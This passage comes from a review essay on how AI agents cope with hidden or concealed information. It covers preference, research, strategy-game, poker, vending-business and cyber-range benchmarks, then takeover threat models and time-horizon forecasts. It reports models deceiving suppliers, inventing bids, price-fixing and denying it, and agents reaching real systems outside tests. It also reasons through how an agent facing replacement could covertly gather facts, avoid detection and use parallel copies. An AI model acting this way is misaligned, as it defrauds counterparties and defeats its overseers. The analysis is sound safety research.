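| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.8% | 23.9% | 5.9% | 29.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.8% | 26.3% | 7.9% | 24.3% |
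| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 18.9% | 12.9% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.9% | 13.1% | 10.2% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 19.7% | 16.0% | 14.1% | 33.7% |

Picking at random from the search results would give a suitable option roughly a fifth of the time. Seven of the 11 models scored between 17% and 22%, so most did about as well as chance. The best three did better than chance, but none learned more than about a quarter of the preferences by asking.

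Claude Sonnet 4 learned the most preferences but recommended suitable options less often than GPT-4o did. The researchers conclude that models can learn what a user wants and still fail to take it into account. This may partly explain the result, but GPT-4o also played the user in every conversation, and a model may find hints from a copy of itself easier to interpret.

When Qian and colleagues let agents recommend several options and counted the best one, GPT-4o's success rate doubled to 72.5%, but the share of preferences it had learned fell from 27% to 15%. It did better by covering more possibilities, which is of little use to someone who can choose only one. Giving agents more turns did not reliably raise their scores, and the extra conversation was often repetitive or off topic.

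Scores also fell when more preferences applied to the same part of the trip. Agents did better when the same number of preferences was spread across more parts. A recommended hotel has to satisfy all of the user's hotel preferences, so one undiscovered preference can make the recommendation wrong. Partial knowledge hurt performance in HiL-Bench for the same reason.

Qian and colleagues designed UserBench to capture how people's intentions develop in conversation, but its simulated user has fixed preferences from the start and only reveals them gradually. The benchmark therefore does not test whether an agent can help someone who has not yet formed a preference.

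The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a baseline. OpenAI says that Astra is substantially better at understanding what users intend, but Astra was one of the models whose average score fell on the reworded requests in PersonaCUABench.

### Meeting a standard that nobody has written down

Even experts find it hard to say in advance what a good answer to an open research question would look like. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two such questions. Each came from a paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so the agents could not look up the findings. Each paper's original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. Kirgis and colleagues call this method a shadow evaluation.

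One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the input to a type of model that works with tables has shifted away from the data the model is suited to. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional GPU credit, and full access to a computer and the web.

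The agents did all the engineering, needing human help with only one technical problem, a bug in OpenClaw. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired a group of rented processors that kept crashing because of a missing system directory. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers.

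| Criterion | Personas paper | Data-shift paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

Both reviewers objected to how the agents chose their data and experiments. The agents relied on small sets of hand-picked or synthetic examples. In the data-shift paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could help. The reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both reviewers also found the writing dense and said it obscured what mattered.

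The failures began early, when the agents dropped their opening ideas after quick tests too small to be conclusive. The reviewers thought those ideas were reasonable and close to their own. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five. The data-shift agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never changed direction in the remaining 100-plus hours. Each agent started with its most ambitious idea, so discarding ideas too quickly left it with its weakest one.

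### Was the missing standard the problem?

The agents could learn something about what the reviewers wanted from the conference's review criteria and by sending drafts to AI reviewers. The AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later named, including the hand-picked examples. The agents' own reviewing assistant did not rate any draft good enough to accept in about fifteen rounds of review.

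The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than redesigning the research. The AI reviews listed the serious faults alongside many small ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. They also gave too much credit to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools. So the agents had much of the relevant information but did not know which criticisms were fatal. That kind of judgement is probably the hardest part of the standard to write down. Kirgis and colleagues caution that the AI reviewers might have rejected any paper. The experiment included no good paper, so it could not test whether the reviewers recognised quality.

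Some of the failures involved written rules rather than unwritten standards. Both papers exceeded the length limit in the instructions, which alone would have led the conference to reject them without review. The agents also ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. An agent that forgets a written rule after several days has a problem with long tasks in general. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about the deeper cause. Their proposed explanations include a lack of creativity and an inability to abandon an early conclusion.

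A repeat of the data-shift experiment used GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness. The agent again made no new contribution and ran experiments that were too small. It did find a real dataset with the kind of shift in question, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. But it made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days.

Two papers are very little evidence of how often agents could succeed. An agent that produced an acceptable paper half the time would still fail both times in a quarter of such experiments. The low scores make it less likely that the papers were close to acceptable, but the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them, and they had already answered the same question in their own way. The lead researchers also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves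 without limit.

The setup may also have hurt the agents' performance. The bug in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other, and each restart erased part of the agent's context. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing, which may have pushed the data-shift agent towards its sweeping negative claim. They had only six days, while the original authors had spent months. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, because neither agent in the main experiment used the resources it had. They plan to repeat the test with more papers and with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

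## How do agents fare when other actors hold the missing information?

An agent may need facts held by people or systems with their own aims. These actors may stay silent, give false answers, or notice the agent's questions and change their plans. In the tests discussed so far, the reviewers who rejected the agents' research papers and the simulated users who answered questions about incomplete tasks had no reason to mislead the agents, and the puzzles in ARC-AGI-3 stayed the same however the player explored them.

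### Unseen and concealed facts

A fact is merely unseen when the agent cannot observe it directly but nobody is trying to hide it. The location of a sales file in an unfamiliar folder is one example. A fact is concealed when another actor chooses what to say or do partly to keep the agent from learning it.

An answer is weaker evidence when the person giving it may be hiding something. Suppose an agent is 70% confident that September's refunds are in the sales file, and it asks a clerk on the finance team. A clerk with nothing to hide gives the right answer 95% of the time, so if he says the refunds are in, the agent's confidence should rise to 0.665/0.68, or about 0.98. But a clerk who would cover up forgetting to enter the refunds will say they are in whether or not he entered them. If the agent knew he was this kind of clerk, his answer would leave its confidence at 0.7. If it thinks there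 is a one in five chance that he is, its confidence should rise to 0.672/0.744, or about 0.90. An agent that ignores the possibility of concealment will be too confident, and asking the same clerk again won't help.

Asking a question can also change the information the agent is looking for. The clerk learns from the question that somebody is checking, and he may then enter the refunds or alter the dashboard that the agent planned to consult next. If the clerk follows a fixed policy, the agent can still treat him as part of the environment, because his policy becomes part of the transition and observation functions. If he learns from what the agent does, his behaviour depends on his beliefs about the agent, so those beliefs become part of the hidden state too.

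Some hidden information can also change during a game. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) notes that tests of hidden information usually fix the secret at the start, as with a dealt hand or an assigned role. It instead uses a game in which each player secretly chooses which piece has royal status and can transfer that status during play without the opponent seeing. A correct inference about the royal piece can therefore be out of date a few moves later.

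### Inferring what other civilisations want

An actor's aims can be hard to see even when it isn't hiding them. *CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can infer such aims from behaviour in Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations expand, trade, form alliances and fight. Models make predictions at 1,900 points across 475 game worlds, each with three to ten civilisations controlled by the game's built-in AI. At each point, the model receives a summary of events and text reports from three moments in the game, usually 40 turns apart.

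The game records its full internal state, so the researchers can check a model's beliefs against it. Models rank the civilisations on four hidden traits: aggression, and preferences for expansion, trade and building. They also infer three hidden rules of the world, such as how often disasters strike, but do not have to infer the civilisations' attitudes towards each other. The researchers also edit attitudes, traits, treasuries and other features in saved games, ask the model what will happen, and run the game with and without the edit to check the prediction.

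The table shows accuracy when the model could see reports on every civilisation and when it had only one civilisation's view. The baseline is a coin toss for traits and effects, and always choosing the most common answer for rules.

| Model | Traits: all / one view | World rules: all / one view | Direction of an edit's effect: all / one view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% / 50% | 40% / 40% | 50% / 50% |
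| GLM-5.3 | 50% / 50% | 44% / 46% | 57% / 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% / 50% | 43% / 45% | 61% / 61% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 54% / 51% | 48% / 48% | 65% / 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% / 52% | 50% / 48% | 63% / 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a manual and tools | 56% / 53% | 70% / 61% | 76% / 79% |

The trait scores are close to chance, but the civilisations' behaviour also gives only weak evidence of their traits. A statistical model given 33 measures of each civilisation's behaviour over the previous 80 turns ranked only 59% of pairs correctly, and 66% when the two civilisations differed widely. The manual, which covered the game's formulas and the built-in AI's logic, raised Sol's accuracy on world rules by 20 percentage points but barely changed its accuracy on traits.

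A model could forecast well without accurate beliefs about the other civilisations. GLM-5.3 was the best of the 11 main models at forecasting quantities such as treasuries and army sizes, although it ranked traits no better than a coin toss. A forecasting score of 0 means no better than extending the recent trend, and the estimated limit for a predictor that knows everything except future random events is about 0.68. GLM-5.3 scored 0.37 with reports on every civilisation and 0.12 with one civilisation's view, while Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.33 to 0.19. The restricted view also changed which civilisations the questions covered, so lost information may not fully explain these drops.

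Most models predicted the direction of an edit's effect better than chance, but they predicted its size poorly. With the wider view, all 11 models did worse than a predictor that always answered "no change". They revised their forecasts about as much after real edits as after edits designed to have little or no relevant effect.

That tendency could hurt an agent in a contest, because an agent that overestimates a threat will spend resources on defence. Li and colleagues saw this when they let stronger models advise a weaker one playing the game. Sol recommended higher taxes to pay for defences against an attack that never came, and research slowed as a result. In another game, Opus 5 noticed that the player had mistaken a possible loss for a certain one, and redirected the player's remaining gold to a single defender, which saved two cities. On average, advice from Sol and Opus 5 improved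 short-term plans more than advice from Kimi K3, although Kimi K3 was better at forecasting quantities. With only four advisers, this pattern is suggestive rather than established.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest composite score of any unaided model, 36.6 on a scale where 100 is the estimated ceiling. Opus 5 scored 29.5, and Sol with the manual and tools scored 51.2. Astra's score is based on 60 decision points, so it is less precise than the others.

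In this benchmark, the model reads a record and cannot test how a neighbouring civilisation would react to an offer. The civilisations don't know that a model is studying them and have no reason to disguise their traits, but even the best models learned little about their aims. A civilisation trying to look peaceful would presumably be harder to read.

### Games in which players keep secrets

In poker, a skilled opponent can limit what its actions reveal. Suppose the pot holds $100 and the opponent bets another $100. Calling wins $200 if the bet is a bluff and loses $100 otherwise. If one bet in three is a bluff, the expected gain is 1/3 × 200 − 2/3 × 100 = 0, so calling is no better on average than folding, however carefully the player thinks about the bet. A player can exploit an opponent that bluffs more or less often than this, but only if it notices.

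*Instrumenting Failure* (2026) tests for a more basic weakness, acting the same way whatever the state of the game. Language models play small card, dice and bidding games against four kinds of opponent: one that always bets, one trained by playing against itself, a Bayesian one, and one that follows CFR+, an algorithm for computing near-optimal strategies in games with hidden information. In Liar's Dice, the model OLMo ignored the state in 26% to 39% of the situations compared, depending on the opponent, while the CFR+ strategy did so in 2% to 4% of the same situations. Qwen never ignored the state in Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards.

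Taking the same action regardless of the state can be sensible. In the bidding game Goofspiel, OLMo and the reference strategy both ignored the state in every situation compared when playing against the CFR+ opponent. Without that reference, the evaluation would have scored sensible play as a failure.

*LLM Poker Arena*, a small independent project, measured how much money six models from 2025 won or lost when they played each other in two-player matches of 1,000 hands of Texas Hold'em. GPT-5 did best, winning an average of 143 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of two forced bets). A player that folded every hand would lose only about 75, because it would alternately lose one big blind and half of one. GPT-5's opponents therefore lost to it almost twice as fast as if they had always folded, so its result probably reflects their weak play as much as its own skill. DeepSeek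 won the most hands but had the worst overall result, so the share of hands won is a poor measure of skill here.

Larger organisations have built similar tests. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) introduced a poker benchmark in which models have to infer their opponents' cards and adapt to their style of play. The same platform added Werewolf, a game in which a few players are secretly werewolves and the rest try to identify them through discussion. According to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led all the platform's rankings at the time. Google makes those models and runs the platform with Kaggle. The rankings also compare models only with each other, so they don't show how the models would do against experienced human players.

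In Werewolf, models seem better at deceiving than at detecting deception. *Confident at the moment of action* cites results from WOLF, a 2025 evaluation in which werewolves made deceptive statements on 31% of their turns. When other players judged whether a statement was deceptive, they were right about 52% of the time, little better than chance. When they called a statement deceptive, they were right 71% to 73% of the time, so most of their errors were probably deceptions they missed. *Confident at the moment of action* notes that these figures are weakened by WOLF's reliance on the speakers' own reports of whether they had been honest.

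Win rates are a less reliable measure of this ability than they appear. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) uses a nine-player version of Werewolf and argues that researchers should examine the decisions within each game, because final win rates vary so much by chance. In a series of 20 games, a player with a true win rate of 50% would win at most seven or at least 13 about a quarter of the time. A team can also win despite one member's bad judgement.

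The board game Diplomacy adds promises that nobody can enforce. Seven players control European powers, negotiate in private, and then reveal their orders simultaneously. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) covers 16 language models and compares selected ones by having each play France in 20 games against an identical set of opponents. The score is:

Game score = years survived + supply centres held + years left if the player wins

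Suppose a game can last 20 years. A player eliminated in year 5 scores 5, and one that reaches the end with 10 supply centres scores 30. A player that wins in year 12 with 18 centres scores 20 + 18 + 8 = 46, because the formula credits a winner with surviving to the end. A high score doesn't show how a player succeeded. It could have recognised which promises were false, or taken territory from opponents who believed everything.

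Players also need to remember how others have behaved. In a study of extended Texas Hold'em, also cited in *Confident at the moment of action*, only agents with persistent memory began to model their opponents over repeated hands.

These games simplify concealment because each player knows the rules, the possible roles or cards, and that others may lie. The agent questioning the clerk has to consider the possibility of deception without being told about it.

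### A year with unreliable suppliers

In longer tests, an agent gets a broad goal and has to discover whom it can trust. In *Vending-Bench 2*, from the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, starting with $500, and is scored on its final account balance. It has to find suppliers, negotiate prices, and learn what customers will buy. According to Epoch AI, this version added adversarial suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds.

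One early failure was misplaced trust. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs' finding that GPT-5.1 had "too much trust in its environment and its suppliers". It once paid a supplier before receiving an order specification, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. It also paid $2.40 for cans of soda and $6 for energy drinks.

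Later models finished with much more money:

| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | just under $5,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | just over $8,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |

Each average comes from only five or six runs. The difference between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 is much smaller than the margin of about $2,100 that Andon Labs gives for Opus 5, so it is not evidence of progress. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Astra is far too large to dismiss as noise.

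Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's balance. It calculated this figure without having a person play the simulation, so the estimate is better evidence that agents can improve than of how far they trail people. The balance also reflects pricing, stock control and negotiation together, so a model could double its score by choosing better products while still accepting every supplier's claims.

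Results have also varied among one company's models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 earned less than earlier versions and showed no examples of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour seen in them. A more honest agent may earn less when deception is profitable. But Opus 4.8 also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, a separate benchmark, so honesty may not explain the whole decline.

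Many of the other agents also concealed information. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented competing supplier bids, broke truces with rivals and ignored refunds. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that all three models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Opus 5.5 still earned less than Opus 5, so willingness to deceive did not guarantee a better result.

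Opponents are more capable in the Arena version, where several models run machines at the same location. According to Futurism, Opus 4.6 organised price-fixing with its rivals and steered them to expensive suppliers, which it later denied. In four games between the September models, GPT-6 Sol's balance averaged $10,530 (27% below what it earned alone), Opus 5.5's $8,094 (12% below) and Grok 4.7's $7,930 (25% below). Some of the drop must come from sharing customers, so it doesn't measure how badly the models misjudged each other.

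Every run starts afresh, so suppliers don't remember a model that cheated them in an earlier run, which removes a major reason for the model to be honest. Customers can't take the model to court either, and the lost money isn't real. Starting afresh also prevents suppliers from learning over several runs which lies a model believes.

### Shops with real customers

Anthropic and Andon Labs have tried similar businesses with real people. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It was instructed to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent had to learn what its customers wanted from a shop, though they had their own interest in low prices.

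IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the agent could research suppliers, respond to requests, set prices and manage stock, but failed to make a profit because its mistakes and exploitable discounts added up. Unlike simulated suppliers that start afresh in every run, real customers can learn an agent's weaknesses. A customer who gets an undeserved discount can come back for another or tell a colleague.

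A trial in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom in December 2025 also went badly. One agent ran a kiosk with $1,000 and another acted as chief executive. The business ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The second agent's management evidently did not prevent bad purchases.

A second phase of Project Vend did better, but Anthropic and Andon Labs had introduced a newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and new roles at the same time, so IntuitionLabs notes that it is impossible to tell how much each change contributed. The newer model may have been harder to manipulate, or the tools and instructions may have left customers less to exploit.

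The wider network of real machines was also small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven machines, six language models, more than 500 users and just over $14,000 in total sales. Customers in such trials may also push an agent harder than ordinary shoppers would, because they enjoy testing it. The trials are useful for finding weaknesses, but not for estimating how often an agent would fail in an ordinary shop.

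### A computer network without defenders

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether agents can find their way through a simulated company network. The test, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. The agent has to discover the network's layout itself.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Both had a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, and AISI expected a larger budget to improve results further.

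AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be chance. But the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before, and the earlier checkpoint had failed.

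These results show that some agents can keep discovering what they need over a long sequence of steps when the hidden state is a technical system. They are weaker evidence about concealment, because nobody in the network is trying to stop the agent. AISI says its simulations lack active defenders and defensive tools, and agents face no penalty for actions that would trigger security alerts. AISI also gave Mythos Preview access to the network and explicitly directed it to attack. It concludes that the model can at least attack small, weakly defended systems under those conditions, but AISI cannot say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

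Even a small risk of detection could matter over 32 steps. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent would otherwise succeed 60% of the time, and each step carries an independent 2% chance that a defender notices and ends the attempt. The agent would avoid detection in about 52% of attempts (0.98³²), and its success rate would fall to about 31%. If the chance were 5% per step, its success rate would fall to about 12%. Real defenders may miss alerts or respond too late, and an agent that knew about them might act more cautiously than it has reason to in the current test.

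A simulated network also disappears when the test ends, so errors have no lasting consequences. Developers disclosed in 2026 that agents under test had reached real systems outside the test, which shows that some discovery happens outside designed tasks.

AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time responses to its simulations, which would test whether an agent can gather information while defenders try to detect it. The simulations would still leave out defenders who study one attempt and prepare for the next, unless AISI lets them keep what they learn between runs.

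## Does a long benchmark horizon show that a system could carry out an adversarial plan in the open world?

An adversarial plan is one that other people would try to stop if they knew about it, and an attempt at takeover is the extreme case. The argument that a long time horizon shows a capacity for such plans has a simple form:

1. An AI system completes half of the benchmark tasks that take a skilled person a month.
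2. A certain adversarial plan would take skilled people about a month.
3. The system could therefore carry out that plan about half the time.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that human working time predicts an agent's success as accurately on adversarial plans as on benchmark tasks. Most of the disagreement is about this assumption, but the claim that the plan would take a month is also harder to defend than it looks.

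### Who draws the inference and who warns against it

Nobody can safely test the conclusion by letting a system attempt a takeover. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) points out that once a loss of control is observable, it may be too late to prevent it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes assessing this risk as much more a matter of prediction than an empirical science. Researchers therefore look for capabilities they can measure in advance. One is the time horizon, which they have measured for models going back to 2019.

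Kwa and colleagues draw a cautious version of the inference. They open by listing dangerous things that a sufficiently capable AI system might do, including developing weapons of mass destruction on its own and copying itself outside human control. They later forecast when AI systems will reach a 50% horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. They chose a month partly because it "intuitively seems" to them that such a system would transform society and might be able to cause catastrophic harm.

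Another of their reasons concerns missing information. New employees often start to be useful after about a month, once they have learned how the organisation works. An AI system with a one-month horizon might pick up context in the same way, and then do work that depends on it. If their main trend continues, such a system would arrive between mid-2028 and mid-2031, or earlier if growth continues at the faster rate seen since 2024.

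Kwa and colleagues limit the forecast to software tasks and say that their tasks may differ systematically from "risk-model relevant tasks", meaning the tasks that matter for catastrophic risk. METR has since been more explicit, calling speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught" in its January note on the limits of its method (METR, 2026). On its results page, METR says that a two-hour horizon does not mean an AI system can do every intellectual task that takes a newcomer two hours.

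Witkin complains in *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer, that people who share the graph often imply that AI systems will soon replace much of the workforce and may pose existential risks. He argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether either will happen.

Official assessments of the risk treat long plans as one requirement among several. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the ability to execute long-term plans alongside the ability to evade oversight, and adds that a system must have a propensity to use them harmfully. The Singapore Consensus lists persuasion, cyber attacks, AI research, and earning or seizing money and computing power. A time horizon measured on software tasks is evidence about some of these abilities but not about propensity.

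### Planning and strategic awareness

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out in more detail what a dangerous system would need. He considers systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capabilities:** the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion, or military and political strategy.
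- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** its model of the world is broad and accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

The game-playing program AlphaGo has the second property but not the third, because its model covers only a Go board. A language model that writes a business plan on request may have neither, since it might not be using the plan to achieve anything. Carlsmith's informal test for strategic awareness is whether the system could answer, roughly as well as people can, questions such as what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

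METR's tasks test planning and advanced capabilities in software and machine learning, but they hardly test strategic awareness, which depends on accurate beliefs about people and institutions the system can only partly observe. In POMDP terms, a strategically aware system needs a good estimate of how people will respond to its actions and a reasonable belief about the current state. An agent could work for a month on a well-specified program without needing either.

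Carlsmith does not assume that the system has long-term objectives or plans continuously. The system might plan only when someone gives it a task. His argument therefore doesn't depend on any particular time horizon, and a short horizon would not be enough to refute it.

### Why a horizon may overstate the capacity

METR rates most tasks by averaging the times of people who completed them, but nobody has completed an AI takeover. An expert could estimate how many hours of work a plan involves, but would also have to guess how the people opposed to it would react. If they change what the plan depends on, some of the work has to be redone, and at some point more work may not help.

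Kwa and colleagues note that even an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system could complete tasks however long they took people, not that it could do everything. Because the horizon is measured by how long people take to complete tasks, it doesn't cover a plan at which people would fail no matter how long they worked.

An agent working against its users also cannot rely on them for information. Suppose the agent that prepares the manager's sales reports learns that the company will replace it, and it has a goal it can pursue only if it keeps running. It needs to know who made the decision, when the change will happen and who reviews its activity. On an ordinary task, it could ask the manager. Here, each question gives her a reason to wonder why the agent is asking, and she would withhold the answer if she knew why. In LHAW, by contrast, agents recovered much of their lost performance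 because a simulated user supplied the missing details on request.

Searching for the facts can also give the agent away. Suppose that a plan depends on ten hidden facts, that the agent would guess each one correctly 80% of the time, and that any mistake ends the plan. If the agent guesses all ten, it succeeds 0.8¹⁰ = 11% of the time. If it checks each fact instead, with a 5% chance per check that somebody notices and stops it, it succeeds 0.95¹⁰ = 60% of the time. If that chance is 20% per check, it succeeds only 11% of the time, the same as guessing. Checking the facts takes the same amount of work at either detection rate, so a formula based only on human time would give the same success rate for both.

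Besides watching for intruders, people who guard information can split it up so that no single person knows all of it, or plant false records to see who uses them. Even an agent that gets an answer without being noticed may therefore have the wrong one.

A critique by Epoch AI gives further reasons for doubt, which also apply to ordinary work. One is missing context. The author describes emails he received that an AI system could not have answered, however well it writes, because it didn't know, for example, whether he wanted the job on offer or what he had discussed with a colleague in person. Most of the facts hidden from a system carrying out an adversarial plan would likewise be in people's heads or in unrecorded conversations.

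The critique also shows that horizons depend heavily on the field. Its author cites a rough calculation by Tamay Besiroglu in which chess programs of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days. Those programs could beat strong human opponents but had no general ability to plan against people. Chess has an opponent, but both players see the whole board, so the programs' long horizons were not evidence that they could handle contests where important facts are hidden.

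Requiring higher reliability also shortens horizons. By Epoch AI's extrapolation, a system with a one-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of less than a minute at 99%. METR says it cannot measure horizons at 99%, which would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, finds that even at 80% success METR's figures overstate capability about tenfold, because they describe a task of typical difficulty and ignore how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty.

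How much reliability matters depends on the attempt. A system that expected to be replaced anyway might accept poor odds, so an attempt can be dangerous without 99% reliability. Keeping a plan secret over hundreds of steps comes closer to requiring it, because one careless step can expose all the earlier ones.

Witkin objects to the benchmark itself. He matched 35 of its HCAST task families to published information and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks but no public solutions. If a model saw a solution in training, its score may partly reflect recall rather than discovery. An adversarial plan would depend on guarded facts that are unlikely to be in any model's training data.

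He also argues that METR's main result should have been the one for the messier half of its tasks, on which no model's average success rate exceeded 30%. That figure is less damaging than it sounds, because Kwa and colleagues found that messier tasks also tended to be longer. The low average is probably due in large part to length, which the time horizon already takes into account.

### Why the gap may matter less

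Some weaknesses that agents show on underspecified tasks would not affect a system pursuing its own goal. In AM-Bench and UserBench, much of the difficulty is finding out what somebody else wants. A system with its own objective doesn't need to learn it from a user, and nobody marks it down for an unexpected interpretation. Poor results on vague requests are therefore weak evidence that a system could not pursue a plan of its own.

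A system with its own goal would not have to work out what someone else wants, but it would still need workable subgoals. Carlsmith defines power as the kind of thing that helps many different agents pursue many different objectives, and he argues that suitably capable planners would have reasons to seek it by default. A system could therefore arrive at a subgoal such as "obtain more computing power" from general knowledge. But that subgoal is as underspecified as the manager's request for "the numbers". It doesn't specify whose computers to use, how to get access to them or how much risk to accept, and the answers depend on hidden facts.

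An AI system may also start with more information than an outsider. Language models contain a lot of information about how companies, software and governments work, and one that a company has used for months may have access to its code, documents and messages. The contractors in METR's study were much slower than the code's maintainers largely because they lacked such context. A system deployed inside an organisation could have context closer to that of the maintainers, so the critics' point about missing context applies less to it than to a model that starts each task without information about its surroundings.

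Copies of a system could explore in parallel. In the plan with ten hidden facts, guessing succeeds 11% of the time. If ten copies tried the plan against ten separate organisations, and the outcomes were independent, at least one would succeed 68% of the time. If all ten tried it against the same organisation, they would face the same facts and gain nothing by making the same guesses. But if each fact had two possible answers and the copies divided the ten likeliest combinations among them, one copy would have the right combination 35% of the time.

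Both figures assume that one failed attempt doesn't alert anyone to the others. In a benchmark, the software resets after a failure, but people who discover one copy misbehaving in the open world are likely to check the rest. The value of exploring in parallel therefore depends largely on whether defenders share what they learn.

The system also doesn't need a complete plan at the start. It could take one step, see what happened and choose the next, as a good policy for a POMDP does. It would then need to know less in advance. This approach suits objectives for which many intermediate positions are useful, but it works best when mistakes have minor consequences. Epoch AI makes a related point about automation. People could in principle divide all work into one-second tasks, but a system that could do each task still couldn't run the economy, because dividing the work creates new problems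 with keeping context and tracing failures to their causes.

Some routes to catastrophe may not involve a long secret plan. The Singapore Consensus describes accidental and intentional scenarios involving one or many systems, and adds that people could cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems. Carlsmith's argument concerns the combined effect of many systems seeking power. If people voluntarily hand over decisions, the systems need not discover guarded facts to gain influence. A long benchmark horizon would not be the main reason to fear these routes, so a short horizon in environments with hidden information would offer little reassurance about them.

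### A fixed delay or a growing one

Even if the critics are right that open-world plans are much harder than benchmark tasks, rapid growth in horizons could make the gap unimportant within a few years. That depends on how the gap changes as the systems improve.

The optimistic case for a quick catch-up treats missing information as a constant factor. If the benchmark horizon doubles every D months and the open-world horizon is always k times shorter, the open-world horizon reaches a given length when the benchmark horizon is k times that length. The delay is:

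Delay = D × log₂ k

| Open-world horizon is shorter by a factor of | Delay if horizons double every 4 months | Delay if horizons double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 months | 23 months |
| 40 | 21 months | 37 months |
| 100 | 27 months | 47 months |

METR found that time horizons doubled roughly every four months after 2024 and every seven months over the longer run. At the four-month pace, even a 100-fold gap in time horizon would close in little more than two years. The 5-to-18-fold difference between contractors and maintainers would close in 9 to 17 months.

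Kwa and colleagues use the same reasoning to defend their forecasts. Starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, they calculate that a one-month horizon would arrive 4.8 years after o1's release. That date would be 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half as long, and 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long. An error in the starting horizon therefore changes the forecast much less than an error of the same proportion in the doubling time.

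Now suppose that missing information slows the growth of the open-world horizon. Both horizons start at one hour, but the benchmark horizon doubles every four months and the open-world horizon every eight. The open-world horizon would then reach a working month about 30 months after the benchmark horizon did, and a working year of 2,000 hours about 44 months after. The delay grows with the length of the plan, whereas it would be the same for every length if missing information only reduced the horizon by a constant factor.

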